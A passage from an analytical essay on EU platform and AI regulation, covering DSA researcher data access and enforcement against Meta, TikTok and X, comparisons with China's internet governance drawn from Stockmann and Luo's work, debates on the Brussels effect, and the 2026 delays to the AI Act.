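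They recommend standard categories of data and standard contracts, training for DSCs and university staff, and dedicated funding. The funding proposal fills a gap in the 2023 brief, which only recommended ways for public authorities to organise themselves. Stronger DSCs can process applications faster, but they can't pay for a university's lawyers. Officials also can't follow the brief's first recommendation, to learn from vetted research, until researchers have obtained the data and published their findings.

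### Who enforces access

The brief describes the Commission as a "last resort enforcer" that would step in mainly when DSCs recommended an investigation. This resembles the Commission's 2020 proposal, in which the authority in the platform's home country acted first. But the final law, adopted six months before the brief, gives the Commission sole power to enforce the duties that apply only to VLOPs and very large search engines, including Article 40, and lets it open a case without waiting for a DSC. Ireland's DSC therefore decides who may have most platforms' data, and the Commission penalises platforms that refuse to provide it.

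This weakens the brief's argument about companies choosing a lenient regulator. If a VLOP left Ireland, a different authority would vet researchers, but the Commission would still enforce the rules against the company.

Central enforcement was a response to the failures of the GDPR, but it has its own problems. DSCs must be independent of their governments, but the Commission is a political body that also negotiates trade agreements. Pierri and colleagues note that opponents of the DSA have used the threat of tariffs against it, and a trade negotiator has more reason to give way to such threats than an independent regulator. The Commission has also been slow. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*,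 2025). Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports Meta's reply that its data access tools complied with the law.

More than a year later, both cases on researcher access appear to be unresolved. In November 2026, the Commission made Meta's commitments on reporting tools and appeals binding, but these don't cover researchers' access to data. A Commission spokesperson said other investigations had produced no similar agreements because platforms had not offered strong enough commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

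The case against X has gone furthest. Part of X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was for failing to give researchers access to public data, as Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next* explains. X and Musk, supported by the US government, are asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, but X has also had to propose remedies. It has promised to screen applications faster, provide public data for free and stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. An outside auditor is to check the changes.

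The national DSCs gave their view of this plan through the European Board for Digital Services, which concluded in June 2026 that the audit measures, and therefore the plan as a whole, were insufficient. The Board had good reason to doubt the audit measures, since X had replaced its last critical auditor. Despite the Board's conclusion, the Commission accepted the plan a month later, after clarifying several points that X must take into account (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)). X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes and must then submit the audit.

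## China's experience and the reach of Europe's rules

The DSA leaves most decisions about individual posts to platforms and national courts, but in the spring of 2020 that was not yet certain. On 20 May that year, Stockmann published an opinion article in EUobserver, *China's cat-and mouse game blocking web content no model for EU*. Several days earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had cautioned Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, about following China's policy of blocking content, according to the Hertie School's *China's cat-and mouse game with internet users is no model* (2020).

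### The 2020 warning

Stockmann thought the EU was starting to put safety before liberty, as Beijing had done for two decades. Governments were trying to strengthen moderation by making platforms liable for what users post. In her view, such rules "mask the symptoms but do not cure the underlying causes" of harmful content. People who reject the moderators' standards move to less mainstream spaces and organise there. The big platforms then look safer, while the remaining threats become harder to assess and may grow.

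Her reading of Brussels was partly right. *Favouring Platforms over Citizens?* (Falkner, 2026), a University of Vienna working paper based on press coverage of the DSA negotiations, describes several commissioners who appeared to favour a tougher law. Breton answered yes in February 2020 when asked whether platforms should be accountable for the content they host. In April the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, was open to legal action against false news. But the Commission was divided, as incoming commissioners had already suggested in October 2019 that the DSA would keep hosts' limited liability.

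Stockmann's later research gives mixed support to the Chinese half of her comparison. Stockmann and Luo (2025) report in *The Digital Dilemma* that only about 12% of internet users in a 2018 survey got around the Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign sites, to look for political information. That is still roughly 100 million people, but most users stayed inside the state-supervised network. In a podcast interview (Hendrix, 2026, *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*), Stockmann also described users moving from WeChat to video-streaming services and smaller platforms with less moderation, though "underground" seems too strong a word for much of that movement.

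Unlike Chinese users, Europeans face no firewall, so they can leave a strict platform more easily. A group that moves from Facebook to an obscure forum may be harder for the police to watch, but it usually loses much of its audience. China's experience can't show which effect is larger, particularly since Chinese censors also suppress political criticism that a broad public may want to read.

Her point about symptoms applies best to blocking whole websites, which European authorities still do. EU DisinfoLab (2026) discusses a French case about making the internet company Cloudflare block sites to enforce sanctions. Cloudflare runs one of the directories that turn a web address into a server's location, and the block removes a site from that directory. Anyone whose device uses a different directory can still open the site, so people may get around the block by accident. EU DisinfoLab also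 warns that such a measure can look like meaningful action and so undermine fuller solutions.

### Whether the DSA answers the warning

The DSA avoided most of what Stockmann feared. Lawmakers kept the liability exemption and the ban on forcing platforms to monitor everything users post. Falkner recounts that France, Italy and Spain wanted platforms to stop pirated material from reappearing after removal, and some members of the European Parliament wanted platforms to remove problematic content within 30 minutes, but the DSA includes neither requirement. Platforms have no duty to remove content that is harmful but lawful. The Commission can seek to cut off access to a whole platform only after exhausting its other powers, and even then it must ask the national Digital Services Coordinator to request a temporary order from a court.

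The law does less about underlying causes, because it leaves the platforms' advertising model in place.

The DSA also does not solve the problem of displacement. Its duties on systemic risk and its researcher access rules apply only to the largest services. If strict moderation on Facebook did push people into small forums, researchers could use the DSA to study their departure but not what they did in those forums.

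### What *Governing Digital China* adds

Stockmann returned to the subject with Ting Luo, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, in Stockmann and Luo (2025), *Governing Digital China*. They start from what they call the "digital dilemma", in which a government wants the economic growth that open networks bring but fears that they will destabilise politics. Democracies face a version of this dilemma too. In a March 2026 interview, Kuo (2026), *Governing Digital China, with Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo*, Stockmann said that German and other European policymakers feel "deeply threatened" by misinformation and online hate.

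Stockmann and Luo think outsiders usually overestimate the Chinese state's control over technology companies by assuming that the Communist Party gives orders and companies obey. Officials do not know how to build a successful payment app or make a message spread online, so they hire companies that do. Firms such as Tencent and Alibaba advise the state and carry out some of its work, including running public relations for local governments and building digital infrastructure. The state comes to depend on their expertise and data, which gives the companies room to bargain.

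The companies in turn depend on their users, whose activity produces the data their business needs. Most Chinese users would like less censorship and more privacy. Stockmann and Luo call the point at which people post less or switch platforms their "bottom line". One person's departure hardly matters, but if a large and valuable group approaches its bottom line, the company has a commercial reason to censor less or to resist official demands for data. Stockmann and Luo call this system popular corporatism, in which the state leads and can still coerce any company, but firms and users also influence the result.

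Alibaba and Tencent, for example, built credit scores from people's payments, which helped those without a bank record to borrow. The two firms resisted the state's requests to share the data centrally, and the authorities treated them more leniently than other companies.

The evidence about users is unusually good for an authoritarian country. Stockmann and Luo interviewed 92 users in 2015 and 2016 and analysed two nationally representative face-to-face surveys, from 2008 and 2018. The response rates were 72% and 67%, compared with about 3% in Stockmann's German surveys on hate speech. The surveys sampled locations by satellite positioning, so they also reached migrant workers, whom surveys based on household lists tend to miss.

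One of Stockmann and Luo's main findings is that people who see online political discussion as more open and diverse also trust the central government more. They take this as evidence that partial openness helps the regime. The direction of causation is less certain, since people who already trust the government may notice less censorship.

The evidence about the companies is thinner. It comes from interviews with 20 academics and product managers in 2015, background conversations with three current or former Alibaba employees, and procurement notices in which public bodies named a company as the only qualified supplier. The notices are strong evidence that officials depended on these firms, but weaker evidence that the firms used that dependence to win concessions. According to Nguyen's report on a November 2025 talk about the book, Luo presented further data in which platforms with closer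 ties to the state tended to face less censorship. That fits the theory, though the state may also choose its partners from firms it already trusts. Most of the fieldwork predates the antitrust campaign that began in late 2020, when the government showed how quickly it could override even Alibaba.

The book makes it harder to use China as a simple warning. In 2020 Stockmann wrote that China "proves that sacrificing freedom for security is no solution". Five years later, she and Luo described a government that had kept both economic growth and political stability by allowing some freedom. Heavy censorship backfires in both accounts, but in the later one the regime fails much less by its own standards.

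It also suggests when European users can put pressure on a platform by leaving. In the interview with Hendrix, Stockmann said that 99% of Chinese internet users are on WeChat and that leaving it is hard in the same way as leaving WhatsApp, where all your friends are. She added that many people left X for Bluesky and other services, but that a platform may choose not to react. How much force the threat to leave has depends on the alternatives, which is a reason to want the interoperability that the DMA requires of messaging services.

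### "Lacks a vision"

At the end of the interview, Hendrix asked what China could teach Europe. Stockmann said that even with the DSA, the DMA, the AI Act and the GDPR, Europe's answer still "lacks a vision". She could see the advantages of each law, but not how the laws would work together or what kind of democracy they were meant to serve. The Communist Party, by contrast, offers Chinese citizens the clear goal of an advanced digital society and leaves them some room to interpret it as long as the country stays stable.

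Most of the positive democratic visions Stockmann had found were decentralised. Her example was Eurosky, which was launched at a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin and aims to make Bluesky, Mastodon and several smaller networks fully interoperable. She was unsure whether to welcome the territorial side of such projects, because separate European services could fragment the internet further.

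A ruling party without legal rivals can announce a single vision much more easily than 27 governments and a divided parliament can, which many people would count in Europe's favour. The process-based approach that Stockmann described in 2023 also deliberately leaves the goals open. Still, the people applying a procedure need some idea of its purpose. VLOPs must reduce risks to "civic discourse", and an auditor can hardly judge whether a company has done enough without some idea of what healthy civic discourse looks like.

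Luo thought Britain's policy was even more confused than Europe's, and that Britain should decide whose approach to follow. She also compared China's current state funds for AI, and the companies they favour, with its earlier support for internet firms.

Stockmann's brief reference to the AI Act in this interview appears to be her only public comment on it. She co-moderated a panel on the law in March 2024, but the Hertie School's *AI regulation must be multistakeholder* records only the panellists' opinions. She does not seem to have taken a position on whether Europe's AI rules will spread, a question other scholars debate.

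### The Brussels effect and AI

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Governments may copy EU laws, or companies may apply EU standards everywhere because running separate versions costs too much. The GDPR, the usual example, influenced privacy laws in California and Brazil, and Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide.

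In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) sets out the case for expecting a Brussels effect in AI. Bradford said AI could be "the next frontier" of the effect, and Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) listed many ways the AI Act could change practice abroad. EU institutions share this hope, and on its *AI Act* page the European Commission describes the law as positioning Europe to play a leading role globally.

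Crum doubts that the Brussels effect will extend to AI, partly because of how companies sell it. The effect is strongest when a firm cannot easily separate its European business from the rest. This is true of social networks, but a company that sells hiring software can offer one version in Europe and another elsewhere. Crum also expects the AI market to be more fragmented than the platform market, since customers can replace one model with another.

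His other reason is that the AI Act, apart from the bans and a few transparency rules, mostly sets up procedures and leaves the standards for later. It also splits supervision between national authorities and the AI Office, and a foreign parliament would struggle to copy a law with no single settled approach. Crum therefore prefers the theory of "experimentalist governance", in which countries facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch one another and borrow what works. On this view, the Act is one experiment among several, and the EU and other countries will learn from each other.

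This argument is more convincing for hiring software than for general-purpose models. A developer trains a large model once, at great expense, and sells access to it around the world. If European law requires the developer to test the model for serious dangers, the results hold everywhere, and making a less tested version for other markets would save little. Developers can also avoid the rules by delaying a release in Europe. Apple delayed several AI features there in 2024, although it blamed the DMA.

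Recent American laws seem to borrow from Europe's rules rather than copy them. *How Wide is the Atlantic* (2026), a conference summary from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, describes US states as legislating in ways similar to Europe, despite an executive order by President Trump aimed at overriding state AI laws. California requires transparency from frontier developers, New York adds incident reporting, and Illinois requires independent safety audits. The AI Act has similar transparency and reporting requirements, but the Illinois audits are closer to the DSA's. These similarities alone don't show that the states took any of this from the EU.

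Stockmann told Hendrix that Russia, Iran and other countries look to the Chinese model, but that a government can reproduce it only if it has the money to become a major customer of technology firms and a tradition of steering the economy. In a limited look at Vietnam and Singapore, she and Luo found some governments paying companies for services in a similar way, but little evidence that anyone had put the whole model into practice. European law may also spread only in part, since another country can copy the text of the AI Act much more easily than it can acquire the EU's market or its regulators.

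### Is EU law rights-based?

Bradford contrasts a market-driven American model and a state-driven Chinese one with a European model driven by citizens' rights. Falkner tested the claim about Europe on the DSA. She collected 664 policy demands from 280 articles in two specialist news services, covering 2019 to 2022, and sorted them into 29 disputes. For the four most contested, she ranked the options from most to least regulation and checked which became law.

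| Dispute (number of demands) | Strictest option | Outcome in the DSA, according to Falkner |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and profiling of users (63) | Ban tracking | Ban on profiled advertising to minors |
| Harmful but lawful content (62) | Monitor all posts for it | No duty to act against it |
| Illegal content (61) | Monitor all posts for it | Notice system without a time limit |
| Liability for users' posts (48) | Treat platforms as publishers | Existing exemption kept |

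Three of the four disputes ended with the least regulation, and the other with the second-least. Falkner concludes that lawmakers consistently put the platforms' wishes ahead of citizens' rights.

The ranking depends on treating more control of content as better for citizens. Stockmann's 2020 article starts from nearly the opposite assumption, as do many civil liberties groups, which believe that a duty to monitor every post would violate privacy and free speech. On that view, the last three rows show lawmakers protecting rights in a way that also happened to serve the platforms' interests. Falkner recognises that someone who ranks free speech far above other values would judge the result on harmful content differently, but people can object to general monitoring without ranking free speech that highly.

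The dispute over tracking supports her argument better, since a ban would have protected privacy without restricting anyone's speech. Even there, she gives the DSA too little credit. It also bans advertising based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as religion or health, and requires VLOPs to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Because she chose the four fiercest disputes, she also leaves out less contested gains for users, such as the right to appeal a platform's decision. The DSA clearly restricts the platforms' business less than its supporters suggested, but her study doesn't establish that it neglects rights.

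Almada and Radu (2024), whose argument Crum summarises, raise a similar doubt about the AI Act. The Act is meant to protect fundamental rights, but its methods come from product safety law, which deals with defects and malfunctions. If it became a global standard, other countries might adopt those methods without getting much protection for rights.

### The AI Act in late 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but several of its main duties do not apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the "digital omnibus" on AI, which amends the Act and postpones parts of it. Companies now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than planned, to meet the rules for most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. High-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already covers have until August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December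 2027*). The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect the same day, also on schedule (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

The omnibus also simplifies obligations for smaller organisations and adds restrictions on AI-generated child abuse material and intimate deepfakes made without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The core duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight, remain the same. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that lawmakers gave themselves more time instead of fixing this. Her criticism also poses a difficulty for Crum's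 theory, because a regulator that experiments should change rules in response to experience, and the high-risk rules have hardly been tried.

National enforcement is late too. Germany published its implementing law on 28 July 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026), almost a year after the deadline for naming authorities. Monsees and Fuß warn in *The AI Act in Germany* (2026) that the division of powers between the federal government and the states could lead to uneven enforcement. Several countries had similar trouble appointing their Digital Services Coordinators.

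American pressure is part of the background to the delay. Crum wrote in August 2025 that the second Trump administration identified closely with the interests of US technology firms and pushed back against EU enforcement. He thought this pressure, together with complaints from European companies and politicians, had led the Commission to consider a pause. Stockmann and Luo note that Meta and X returned to defending corporate autonomy after Trump's re-election, although Zuckerberg had once publicly asked governments for regulation.

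It is hard to say how much Washington contributed. European politicians justified the omnibus as a way to cut burdens and protect competitiveness, and they had domestic reasons to want both. The omnibus also left unchanged the enforcement date for the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to the big American developers. If its main purpose had been to satisfy Washington, it would probably have postponed those rules first.

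Some analysts think Europe needs more than rules to hold its position. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the EU can credibly uphold its regulatory model only if it also pursues an aggressive industrial policy, with European AI champions and investment in infrastructure. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that Europe should turn its regulatory strength into strategic capability. Stockmann and Luo's findings suggest that this approach would have a drawback. Chinese officials helped build national champions, came to depend on them for expertise and infrastructure, and then had to bargain with them over data. A European government that relied on one AI company for its public services might find it hard to regulate that company.
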